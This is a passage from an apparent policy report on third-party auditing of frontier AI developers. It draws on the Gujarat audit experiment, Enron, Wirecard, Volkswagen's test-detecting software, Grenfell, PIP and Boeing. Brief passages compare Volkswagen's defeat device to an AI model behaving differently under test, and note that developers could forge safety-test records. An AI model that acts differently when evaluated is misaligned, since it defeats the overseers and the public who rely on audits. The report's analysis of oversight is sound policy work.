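cD > rmn.

Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $600,000 a year from an AI developer, expects to keep the work for five years, and thinks a critical report would raise the chance of losing it by 50 percentage points. A critical report would then cost the auditor an expected $1.5 million. If the truth has a 2 percent chance of coming out after a dishonest report, the auditor's loss when it does, D, must exceed $75 million for honesty to be more profitable. The Illinois Act has no penalty for an auditor who does poor work, so D would have to come from lawsuits and lost business.

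Income from other services makes this worse. If the auditor also makes $1.5 million a year advising the developer, it loses $5.25 million by being honest, and D must exceed $262.5 million. The auditor may also be checking its own advice.

A company can get a lenient report even if every auditor is honest, because competent auditors disagree about what a vague promise requires. Suppose a company promises "appropriate" testing in its safety framework, and each of five auditors has an independent 20 percent chance of thinking that two days of testing is enough. The chance that at least one of them thinks so is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. The company can ask all five how they would approach the audit and hire the one with the most convenient answer, who will then sincerely believe the report he or she signs.

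Price competition can also lead auditors to do less testing. If the auditor and the client both already know what the report will conclude, every test is a wasted expense, and an auditor who skips the tests can charge less than one who runs them. Careful auditors then have to skip tests too or lose clients.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that different incentives make auditors more honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996, the state's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid a certified auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution in wastewater and chimney gases, and sent the readings to the plant and the state regulator.

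The rules were strict. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years and could audit no more than 15 plants a year. A firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, but plants that reported paying for an audit paid 24,000 on average (about $480). Some reports could be bought for as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the samples.

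Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions, Ahmedabad and Surat, that had to have this kind of audit. They chose 233 at random for the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system ran for two years and had four parts:

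- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditor's readings. These backchecks were unannounced, and half of them took place within ten days of the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, accurate auditors earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

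Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ran backchecks at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. They found that the auditors had falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. Nearly 85 percent of the auditors' readings were within the limit, compared with 56 percent of the backcheck readings.

Many of the auditors seem to have made up numbers that would not attract attention. The table shows the share of airborne particle readings that fell between 75 and 100 percent of the legal limit, which is low enough for a plant to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

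| | Auditors' readings | Backcheck readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report a false pass. Some still cheated, since 39 percent is well above 14 percent.

Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and these firms reported more pollution at the plants under the new one. So the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The Gujarat auditors became much more accurate when the incentives changed, which shows that the bias from being deeply involved in a client's interests is at least not fixed. The business scholar Max Bazerman and his co-authors had suggested that auditors in that position find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial.

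Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues explain this by the penalties. The regulator rarely took severe action against plants just over the limit, so those plants had little reason to fear an honest audit. When its own inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in under 10 percent of cases, compared with more than 70 percent when pollution was above ten times the limit.

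The size of the reduction is less certain than the improvement in reporting. A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1 percent of readings lowers the estimated reduction from 0.21 to 0.11. The researchers believe the extreme readings were genuine because those plants had long records of violations.

### What the experiment can't tell

Every plant in the new system got every change, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. But all the auditors in the new system became eligible for it at the same time, so something else that changed that season could have caused the jump.

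The parts probably also depend on one another. Without backchecks, an auditor could keep inventing numbers and either pocket the higher fee or share it with the plant. Without random assignment, plants would choose their auditors, so auditors would still gain from a reputation for leniency. And if an assigned auditor's fee doesn't cover the cost of sampling, the auditor will probably skip some of the sampling. A legislature that copies only the cheapest part therefore can't expect the same result.

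3ie, a non-profit organisation that supported the study, reports that Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors and double-checking of their work in January 2015. But the experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people who double-check audits might eventually collude with the auditors.

The result is harder to apply to AI. A backchecker can repeat an auditor's measurement at the same wastewater outlet with the same equipment. Some AI tests can be repeated in a similar way, by putting the same questions to the same model. But two careful auditors may honestly disagree about whether a safety committee has real authority, which makes it hard to pay them for accuracy. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year, far more than the AI industry has today.

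The Gujarat regulator could also act on a bad report. In the year before the experiment, it cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants. Illinois has no comparable power over an AI developer. In each year of the experiment, roughly 30 percent of the plants submitted no audit, with little difference between the two systems. Better auditors can't help much with a company that avoids being audited, unless someone punishes it for avoiding the audit.

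### Three failures in finance

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron for 16 years. In 2000, Enron paid it $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Enron used partnerships to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. An investigation for Enron's board, led by the law professor William Powers, found that Andersen had billed $5.7 million, on top of its normal audit fees, for advice on transactions with some of these partnerships, which meant that Andersen was checking accounts it had helped to design.

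In February 2001, Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. An internal email about the meeting mentioned that fees could reach $100 million a year, and the partners decided to keep Enron. Carl Bass, an accounting expert at Andersen, had objected to some of Enron's methods. In March, after Enron complained, Andersen took him off its Enron work. In November, Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits since 1997 by almost $600 million, and it filed for bankruptcy in December.

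Enron brought in less than 1 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion. The partner who ran the audit in Houston had far more to lose if Enron left, while the damage from a scandal would fall on the whole firm. In the formula above, rmn was large for him and much of D fell on other people. A rule that limits how much of an audit firm's revenue can come from one client would not address this unless it also applied to offices and partners.

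Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that turned home loans into bonds paid agencies such as Moody's to rate the bonds, and could switch to a competitor if an agency was too strict. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's gave its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had given that rating in 2006. Its revenue from rating structured products, the category that includes these bonds, rose from $199 million in 2000 to $887 million in 2006.

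This failure was partly an honest mistake, because the agencies' models underestimated how far house prices could fall across the country at once. But Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that suggest bias as well. Griffin and Tang found that, within one agency, the monitoring team judged complex debt products more accurately than the more business-oriented team that rated them. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by bond issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

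In May 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused BF Borgers, a small audit firm in Colorado, and its owner of faking audit work in a massive fraud that affected more than 1,500 company filings. According to the SEC, staff copied the previous year's working papers, changed the dates and recorded planning meetings that never took place. The firm agreed to pay $12 million and its owner $2 million, without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC permanently barred both from auditing the companies it regulates.

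The SEC brought this case against the auditor, and many of the clients may have thought they were buying real audits. Investors reading a BF Borgers report had no way to tell whether the audit was real. A company that doesn't care about safety would not mind buying a fake audit, as long as nobody found out.

### The allegations against Delve

Delve is a start-up that helps other companies show that they meet security and privacy standards. In March 2026, an anonymous writer called DeepDelver accused it of providing fake certificates. Inc. reports that DeepDelver compared allegedly leaked SOC 2 reports, in which outside auditors describe how a company protects data. Every report allegedly used identical words to describe how well a certain security procedure worked. MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026), quotes a further accusation that Delve was fast because it skipped major requirements.

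Delve denies this. It argues that reports naturally overlap when companies use templates based on common standards, and that customers are responsible for reviewing and finishing their own materials. Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve* reports that Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, blames an attacker who he says bought Delve's service under false pretences, stole data and started a smear campaign. He also apologised, saying Delve "grew too fast", and offered customers free new audits and a new network of auditors. Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, parted ways with it.

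The allegations are unproven, and identical wording can't settle them, because standard sentences look the same whether or not anyone ran the tests. This is a reason for any audit rule, including one for AI, to require auditors to keep the underlying evidence where someone else can examine it.

### AI evaluators who want to be let back in

People who evaluate AI models already describe similar pressure. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators feel they must watch what they say about AI companies because "we want them to let us back in." Her account is second-hand, and she doesn't name the evaluators. But in October 2026, Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good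 relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them, according to CalMatters.

A company's control over access to its models can also create this pressure. METR has said in the past that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Even without payment, an evaluator whose reputation depends on testing new models early loses a lot if a company stops giving it early access.

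Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that developers take part in audits voluntarily and have a lot of power over the terms. Critical findings can also bring the developer bad press, which gives evaluators another reason to soften them. Several of the paper's contributors work for evaluation organisations, so they know the problem well but would also benefit from rules that strengthen evaluators. None of this shows that an evaluator has changed a conclusion to please a company. Nobody seems to have run backchecks on AI evaluators as the researchers in Gujarat did on pollution auditors, so the size of any bias is unknown.

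The market is also small. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluations of the most capable models. METR has between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which specialises in testing models for deception, has about 15 to 20. If only six developers need audits, an auditor who loses one loses a sixth of the possible clients. But a developer also has fewer auditors to choose from, and may not find one who is both competent and lenient.

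The big accounting firms are the obvious candidates to enlarge the market, but they also have business ties to AI developers. In 2024, PwC agreed to become the first reseller and largest business customer of OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise. In 2025, Deloitte announced that it would give Anthropic's Claude to more than 470,000 employees. A firm that sells or depends on a developer's products has reasons to stay on good terms with the developer, even if its audit fee is modest.

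Specialised evaluators have research ties with developers, and the Illinois Act doesn't clearly prohibit these ties. It bars a financial interest between the auditor and the developer, but two organisations can write a paper together without either having such an interest. James and Chase Malackowski, who run an AI assurance company, argue in an opinion article in The Korea Times that Illinois does forbid these ties, which seems too strong. A joint project may still make an auditor reluctant to criticise a colleague.

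In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter that addresses some of these problems. They want evaluators to have full editorial control of their reports, and to disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. They also want companies to give several evaluation groups at once the same access as their own safety staff. If one group leaves out a problem that another reports, readers will notice, so softening a report becomes riskier. But having several groups does little if the company chooses all of them and each wants to be invited back.

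### Other ways to choose and pay auditors

Companies, governments or both could instead pay into a common fund that pays the auditors. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, favours a version of this, and Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed the idea too. A fund can set fees high enough for proper work and stop companies from withholding payment after a bad report. But if companies still choose their auditors, an auditor with a reputation for leniency will still get more work.

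Someone also has to set the size of the fund, and companies that want light audits will lobby for a small one. The expert panel that advised California's governor in November proposed a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors, but the money would support CalCompute, a public cloud-computing project, so the conflict of interest would remain. The surcharge would also make each hour of auditing more expensive, so a company that wants the cheapest acceptable audit might buy fewer hours.

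The same panel asked California to consider having the state assign auditors. If officials choose the auditor, a company can't shop for a lenient one, and auditors can't win contracts by being lenient unless the officials prefer lenient auditors. The officials would need to know which auditors are competent and which have ties to the company. With so few auditors to choose from, a random draw might have only one candidate or none.

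Taking the choice of auditor away from the organization being audited doesn't guarantee a good audit, or even a prompt one. A central body appoints auditors for nearly all English local councils and sets the fees, although the councils pay. An independent review in 2020 found that fees were at least 25 percent too low for the work required. By September 2023, nearly 1,000 audit opinions were overdue. Low fees were only one of several causes of the delays.

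Rotation forces a company to change auditors after a fixed number of years. This reduces the future income that an auditor risks by being honest, and the next auditor may discover what the last one missed. The European Union generally requires listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, though countries can allow extensions. The United States considered a similar rule after Enron, and three former SEC chairmen supported it, but Congress required only that the lead partners change.

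Gujarat's experience suggests that rotation alone is not enough. Its old system already had a three-year limit, yet nearly a third of readings were false passes. An auditor who must leave one plant can still use a reputation for leniency to win the next. Rotation also discards what auditors have learned about a client. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than one year may work better where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's business. An AI auditor might spend months learning how a developer stores test results and who can approve a release, so yearly rotation would waste much of that effort.

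Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods before people can move from an auditor to a company it audits, or from the company to the auditor. An auditor hoping for a job at a developer may avoid offending it, and a former employee may go easy on old friends or still own shares in the company. California's coming ban on job-seeking by auditors lasts only until the audit ends, so an auditor could apply to the company the next day.

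AI auditing is a small field, and many of the people who understand frontier models learned about them at the companies that build them. Beth Barnes, for example, worked at OpenAI before she founded METR. A long cooling-off period, such as two years, would keep some of the best-qualified people out of auditing, and might deter others who want to return to a developer later. A narrower rule could let former employees audit other developers immediately and ban them only from auditing their old employer.

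Insurers could also hire the auditors. An insurer wants to know the true risk, because it loses money if it charges a dangerous client too little. Insurers have done something similar before. As the Malackowskis recount, an insurance investigator opened a laboratory in Chicago in 1894 to test electrical products, which were burning buildings down, and it became Underwriters Laboratories.

But if a policy pays at most $200 million, a $20 billion disaster costs the insurer no more than a $200 million one. The insurer therefore has too little reason to pay for audits of the largest risks, which the Illinois Act addresses. A law requiring high coverage would reduce this problem, if any insurer were willing to sell that much. The developer also chooses the insurer, so it could pick one that uses lenient auditors.

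Brundage and colleagues list other funding options, including payments from business customers in high-risk industries and a levy run by an industry body. They don't recommend any one model, because there is little evidence beyond the Gujarat experiment. That experiment supports combining a common fund, an outside body that chooses the auditor and a second party that rechecks some of the work, because each addresses a problem that the others don't.

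### The case for letting companies choose and pay

Defenders of letting companies choose and pay their auditors can point out that auditors have reputations to protect. If hospitals and investors trust only strict auditors, a developer has to hire one. Even in Gujarat's old market, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. They also think reputation works better in markets with a few large auditors, but that recent American history shows it isn't enough without regulatory oversight. An AI company's customers would also have to know which auditors are strict, and for now there is little public record of this.

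The threat of lawsuits also gives auditors a reason to be careful that doesn't depend on a regulator. The end of Arthur Andersen shows how much an audit firm can lose. A jury convicted the firm in 2002 of obstructing justice after its staff destroyed Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm, which once had 85,000 employees, had lost its clients and all but disappeared.

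Liability would probably be weaker for AI audits. American courts have often limited the right of outsiders to sue an auditor for carelessness, and someone harmed by a cyberattack may never have read or relied on the audit report. A small non-profit auditor also couldn't pay for a billion-dollar disaster. Its assets cap D, much as a policy limit does for an insurer.

Speed is a better argument for letting developers choose and pay their auditors. Illinois needs auditors by 2028, and developers have the money to hire them now. They can also choose auditors who understand their particular systems, while a new state office may spend its first years writing rules and recruiting staff. Government isn't always slow, though. The UK's AI Security Institute already has over 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, according to Brundage and colleagues.

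The need for speed is mainly a reason to use the companies' money. A levy on developers could raise the same amount and let someone else choose the auditors. In Illinois, a developer could volunteer for such an arrangement before the law requires it, but a company that doesn't care about safety has no reason to.

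## How have companies deceived auditors who did not collude?

An honest, fairly paid auditor can still reach the wrong conclusion if the company provides forged papers, a specially prepared product or a tidied-up factory. Courts, regulators and public inquiries have documented five such deceptions in detail. Government agencies rather than private auditors checked Volkswagen and Boeing, but similar methods could fool private auditors too. Some of the checkers in the five cases were careless, but investigators have not established that any of them knowingly took part in the deception.

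### Wirecard: forged evidence of money

Wirecard was a German company that processed card payments. It claimed to earn large profits through partner firms in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines, which supposedly handled payments where Wirecard had no licence. Wirecard told its auditor, Ernst & Young (EY), that a trustee held the money from this business in escrow accounts.

EY audited Wirecard's accounts every year. To check that a bank balance exists, an auditor normally writes to the bank, which replies directly to the auditor. Fortune (2020), citing the Financial Times, reported that between 2016 and 2018 EY instead relied on screenshots and documents from Wirecard and a trustee to verify money supposedly held at OCBC, a bank in Singapore. OCBC later said that neither Wirecard nor the trustee had ever had an escrow account there. In 2019 Wirecard said the money had moved to the Philippines,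 and EY also saw statements for the accounts there.

The indictment covers the accounts for 2015 to 2018, so if the prosecutors are right, the deception went undetected through four yearly audits. Journalists at the Financial Times did the most to expose it. They had questioned Wirecard's accounts since 2015, and a whistleblower from its Singapore office later gave them documents. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, responded by temporarily banning investors from betting against Wirecard's shares and filing a criminal complaint against two of the journalists. Wirecard then hired another accounting firm, KPMG, to clear its name, but KPMG could not confirm that the partner business was real. In June 2020, two Philippine banks told EY that the documents supposedly showing Wirecard's money were false. According to ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator, Wirecard announced on June 22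 that €1.9 billion was missing. It filed for insolvency three days later.

Prosecutors put the loss from the fraud at €3 billion. A Munich court has also ordered former board members to pay €140 million in damages, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025). EY received a lighter penalty. The Auditor Oversight Body (2023), which disciplines German auditors, found breaches of professional duty in the audits for 2016 to 2018. It fined the firm €500,000 and banned it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies, banks and similar clients. German law prevented the regulator from naming the firm, but Accounting Today's *EY Germany handed two-year ban after audit failures* identifies it as EY.

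The criminal trial is ongoing, and the judges plan to give their verdict on January 14, 2027, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard*. The former chief executive, Markus Braun, says he is innocent and that others diverted real profits without his knowledge. Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran the Dubai business, has largely confirmed the charges. The presiding judge said in September 2026 that there was no sign the partner business had ever existed, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess*.

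The court has yet to decide who was responsible, but somebody clearly invented the money on purpose. According to the prosecutors, Wirecard was losing money and depended on bank loans, so it needed the false accounts to survive. An AI company that does not care about safety would usually have a real product to sell and much less to hide. But it could use the same method on a smaller scale, for example by forging records of safety tests that nobody ran.

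### Volkswagen: a car that recognised the test

Before a carmaker can sell a new model in the United States, it must show that the exhaust is clean enough. In the standard laboratory test, the car's wheels turn on rollers while the driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds, and instruments collect the exhaust. Carmakers ran most of these tests themselves and sent the results to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which repeated some of them.

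Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised laboratory emissions tests by signs such as the car following a published speed pattern while nobody turned the steering wheel. During a test, the software switched the pollution controls fully on. On the road, it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs. The EPA could not have discovered this by repeating the laboratory test, because the cars would have passed each time.

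Volkswagen sold these cars in the United States from the 2009 model year until September 2015. The International Council on Clean Transportation, an environmental research group, exposed the deception almost by accident. It expected American diesel cars to be cleaner than European ones and paid researchers at West Virginia University to measure the difference. The researchers put portable instruments in three cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen exceeded the emissions limit by 15 to 35 times and another by 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it.

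The researchers published their results in 2014. For more than a year, Volkswagen told regulators that technical faults explained the readings, and it recalled cars for a software update that it said would fix them. It confessed only after officials threatened to withhold approval for its next models. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion fine. Including buybacks, lawsuits and penalties in other countries, the scandal has cost it more than €30 billion.

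When it pleaded guilty, Volkswagen admitted that supervisors had realised around 2006 that they could not design a diesel engine that would both meet the new American emissions limits and attract enough buyers. Some employees objected to using software that recognised emissions tests and put the car in a test mode, and a senior manager told them to go ahead and not get caught. Years later, engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on the road and wearing out parts, so they made the software better at recognising tests and installed the new version in customers' cars during maintenance. The company intended to deceive from early on, though nobody there seems to have wanted dirtier air. AI auditors face a related difficulty, because the model they test may not behave like the one customers use.

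### Kingspan: an old test for a new product

In June 2017, a fire at Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats, killed 72 people. A public inquiry then investigated the companies that made the tower's cladding and insulation, including Kingspan, an Irish building-products firm. BBC News' *Kingspan was dishonest and cynical, Grenfell Inquiry finds* explains that the tower contained only a small amount of Kingspan's K15 insulation, which did not cause the fire. But the inquiry obtained years of Kingspan's internal emails, so its account of the company is unusually detailed.

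A British laboratory tests whether insulation is safe on a tall building by constructing a large section of wall, including the cladding and insulation, and lighting a fire at the bottom. The result applies only to that combination of materials. Few customers read the test reports. Most rely on certificates from organisations such as the British Board of Agrément (BBA), which a Kingspan employee called a "green light of acceptability".

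A wall containing K15, Kingspan's foam insulation, passed a fire test in May 2005. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024) describes how Kingspan then told customers that K15 itself had passed and was suitable for buildings over 18 metres tall. In 2006 Kingspan changed the foam's chemistry and put small holes in its foil covering, though the foil's manufacturer had warned that the holes could let gases from the foam escape and burn. Kingspan sold the new product under the old name and kept citing the 2005 test.

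The first large test of the new K15 took place in December 2007. Ivor Meredith, who worked on fire testing at Kingspan, described it to his managers as a "raging inferno". The laboratory stopped the test early because the building was in danger of catching fire. Three more walls failed by June 2008. That month, Kingspan's technical director wrote that "we can't carry on providing something that we know fails a fire test", but the company continued to provide it.

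The BBA certified K15 four months later. An early draft of the certificate had approved K15 only for buildings up to 18 metres tall, which Meredith called a "disaster". Kingspan's staff discussed sending in the 2005 test data at the last minute, so that the BBA would have little time to examine it. The BBA then copied Kingspan's proposed wording about the test into the certificate. The BBA also wrote in the certificate that K15 had the British "Class 0" fire rating, although it had no test results to support this for the product on sale. For other claims, Kingspan relied on Class 0 tests of the foil without the foam behind it.

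In May 2009, Kingspan obtained another certificate, from Local Authority Building Control, which supported using K15 on tall buildings generally. A senior manager then ended work on improving K15's fire performance. Kingspan could already sell the product, so a company that did not care about safety would have had little reason to keep paying for improvements.

Kingspan withdrew the old test reports only in October 2020, about 14 years after it changed the product, when the inquiry was already examining the company's records. Some people outside Kingspan had seen warning signs much earlier. The inquiry concluded that someone at the testing laboratory had privately told Meredith how badly the insulation burned in 2007, while the laboratory said officially only that the whole wall had failed.

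The Irish Times' *Irish firm Kingspan ‘knowingly created false market’ for insulation used on tower* (2024) says Kingspan was involved in a £150 million settlement over the fire, though Kingspan's share is unclear. Kingspan has apologised for what it calls "totally unprofessional" language in a few internal messages. It also argues that the tower's cladding panels were unsafe with any insulation.

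The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that Kingspan deliberately relied on tests of a different product, and that its managers misled even a sister company that asked why K15 kept burning. Cost and schedule pressures explain part of what happened. Kingspan's technical director described what sounds more like indifference than fraud, telling the inquiry that it was hard in practice to finish every test before selling a new product, and that continuing to test had seemed good enough.

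The certifiers made this easier. According to Housing Today's *Arconic, Celotex and Kingspan slammed for ‘systematic dishonesty’ by inquiry report*, the inquiry concluded that Kingspan's dishonesty succeeded largely because other people were incompetent. Arconic, which made the cladding panels that spread the fire, also took advantage of customers' trust in certificates. In 2006 one of its sales representatives admitted to senior colleagues that the firm had given customers certificates for other products to see if that would keep them happy.

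### PIP: a factory prepared for visitors

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company that made silicone breast implants. To sell them in Europe, it needed approval from a private certification body, so it hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland. TÜV reviewed the design and visited the factory to check that PIP had a proper quality control system.

PIP's approved implant design used medical-grade silicone gel. From around 2001, PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper, unapproved gel that it made from industrial ingredients. TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, and told PIP in advance each time. Before the visits, employees hid the industrial ingredients and the paperwork that mentioned them. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that he had ordered them to deceive the inspectors.

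More visits of this kind would probably have found nothing. But if the ingredients were visible on only half of all working days, eight surprise visits on random days would have had about a 99.6 percent chance (1 − 0.5⁸) of finding them at least once. TÜV could also have compared how much approved gel PIP bought with how many implants it sold. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, TÜV never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants tested.

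The deception lasted about nine years. French surgeons noticed that PIP's implants ruptured unusually often, and in March 2010 inspectors from France's medicines regulator found the unapproved gel. By then, around 300,000 women in 65 countries had the implants. PIP went out of business that month, and in 2013 a court in Marseille sentenced Mas to four years in prison.

The European court ruled in 2017 that certification bodies had to make surprise visits, test products or read business records only if they had evidence that a product might break the rules. A company that hid the evidence well could therefore prevent this duty from arising. A French appeal court nevertheless held TÜV negligent in 2021, and European law now requires surprise visits.

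Mas intended to deceive TÜV, but apparently not to hurt patients. He admitted that the gel was cheaper and unapproved, but insisted it was safe. Of the five cases, PIP comes closest to an indifferent company that cheats to save money.

### Boeing: information that never reached the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve a new airliner before it can carry passengers. The FAA does not have enough engineers to check everything, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do part of the work. These employees act for the FAA, but the manufacturer still pays them. A separate group at the FAA decides how much training pilots need.

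Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the new 737 MAX after a short computer course. If the FAA had required simulator training, Boeing would have owed Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft. The MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. Boeing told the FAA's training group that MCAS activated only in rare high-speed manoeuvres.

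In 2016 Boeing's engineers extended MCAS to much lower speeds, including those just after take-off. One of Boeing's technical pilots, who dealt with the FAA about training, found out that November and wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Neither told the FAA about the change. The FAA's training group removed MCAS from its report, and many pilots flew the MAX without knowing it existed.

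The FAA's training group remained misinformed for about two years. In October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The group learned how widely MCAS operated only after this crash. A similar crash in Ethiopia killed another 157 people in March 2019, and regulators around the world grounded the aircraft.

In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. Most of this was compensation for airlines, and the criminal fine was $243.6 million. The grounding of the 737 MAX and other consequences cost Boeing over $20 billion. A judge dismissed the criminal case in November 2025, after prosecutors and Boeing reached a new agreement.

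It is hard to tell how much of this was deliberate. Prosecutors accepted that the misconduct was not widespread at Boeing and that senior managers had not helped with it. Boeing had told other FAA officials, who judge airworthiness, about the change to MCAS. A jury acquitted the pilot who wrote the message.

But a committee of the US House of Representatives also found failures higher up. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents in this role said they felt undue pressure. A company under such pressure can mislead a regulator without planning to, if everyone who notices a mistake has a reason to leave it for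 someone else to correct.

### How often auditors find fraud

Tips reveal far more fraud than external auditors do. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for fraud investigators, regularly collects cases from its members. In its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), 43 percent of frauds came to light through a tip, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Companies' internal auditors found 15 percent, managers reviewing work found 13 percent, and external auditors found about 2 percent.

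Most of the 2,402 cases involve people stealing from their employer, often in amounts too small to matter to an external auditor, and some of the employers may not have had an external audit. The figures therefore don't show that external auditors miss 98 percent of frauds. Only about 6 percent of the cases involve false financial statements, the type of fraud closest to a company deceiving its auditor.

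Frauds by senior people also last longer. In the ACFE's cases, the typical fraud by an owner or executive went on for 23 months, compared with 8 months for an ordinary employee. False financial statements typically lasted 24 months. The fraudster created false paper documents in 39 percent of cases, and made no attempt at concealment in only 11 percent.

Large listed companies provide a fairer test of auditors, because they all have external ones. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Auditors exposed about 10 percent of them, a larger share than in the ACFE's cases, while employees exposed 17 percent and the SEC 7 percent.

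### What auditors promise about fraud

Under the international auditing standard on fraud, a company's managers and directors have the primary responsibility for preventing and detecting it. The auditor has to obtain reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from fraud or error. Auditors therefore generally don't promise to find a theft too small to change a reader's view of the accounts. Many people assume that finding fraud is an auditor's main job, and accountants call this difference between what the public expects and what auditors promise the "expectation gap".

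Auditors still have to look for signs of fraud. They must stay sceptical even if they have always found the managers honest. They must also allow for managers overriding the company's controls, so they test unusual bookkeeping entries and check managers' estimates for bias. But auditors may normally accept a document as genuine unless they have reason to doubt it, and the standard does not require them to be experts in spotting forgeries.

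This limit is reasonable, since an auditor who had to authenticate every invoice would never finish, but it helps a company that forges documents well. For important facts, the auditor can ask an outsider directly. The international standard on confirmations requires auditors to control these requests, so that the company can't supply a false address or intercept the reply. Wirecard's auditors therefore had a well-known way to check the bank balances. The United States has since tightened its rules on confirming cash.

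Some auditors do less work than the standards require. *Here's why you can't trust a company's financials* (Bloxham, 2015), a column in Fortune, discusses American inspections of audits from 2012 and 2013. In more than a quarter of the audits examined, the auditors had not done enough work to support their conclusions. The share among all audits was probably lower, because inspectors tend to pick riskier ones. A poor audit also doesn't prove that the accounts were false.

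If AI auditors in Illinois follow financial auditing standards on this point, they could accept a developer's test records as genuine unless something looked wrong. They also often couldn't check those records with an outside party, as financial auditors can with a bank, because nobody outside the company would have a copy.

Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for AI audits, and an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. They believe the top two levels are not yet feasible, and they recommend the lowest level, which relies more on what the company provides, as a starting point for frontier AI. Even if developers adopted this recommendation, the audits could not rule out significant deception by a company that does not care about safety.

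### Why famous scandals can mislead

The five cases show how companies have deceived auditors, but not how often. Suppose 50 of 1,000 audited companies try to deceive their auditors. The auditors catch 30 of them and make those companies correct their records before anyone else sees the records. The other 20 succeed, and 5 of their deceptions later become scandals. The public hears about these 5 failed audits but not the 30 successful ones, and might conclude that audits never work. It also doesn't hear about the 15 deceptions that nobody has discovered.

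Dyck, Morse and Zingales found a way to estimate how many frauds stay hidden. When Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed in 2002, its former clients had to find new auditors, and investors and regulators examined these companies more closely. If they were no more dishonest than other companies, any extra fraud that came to light among them would normally have stayed hidden.

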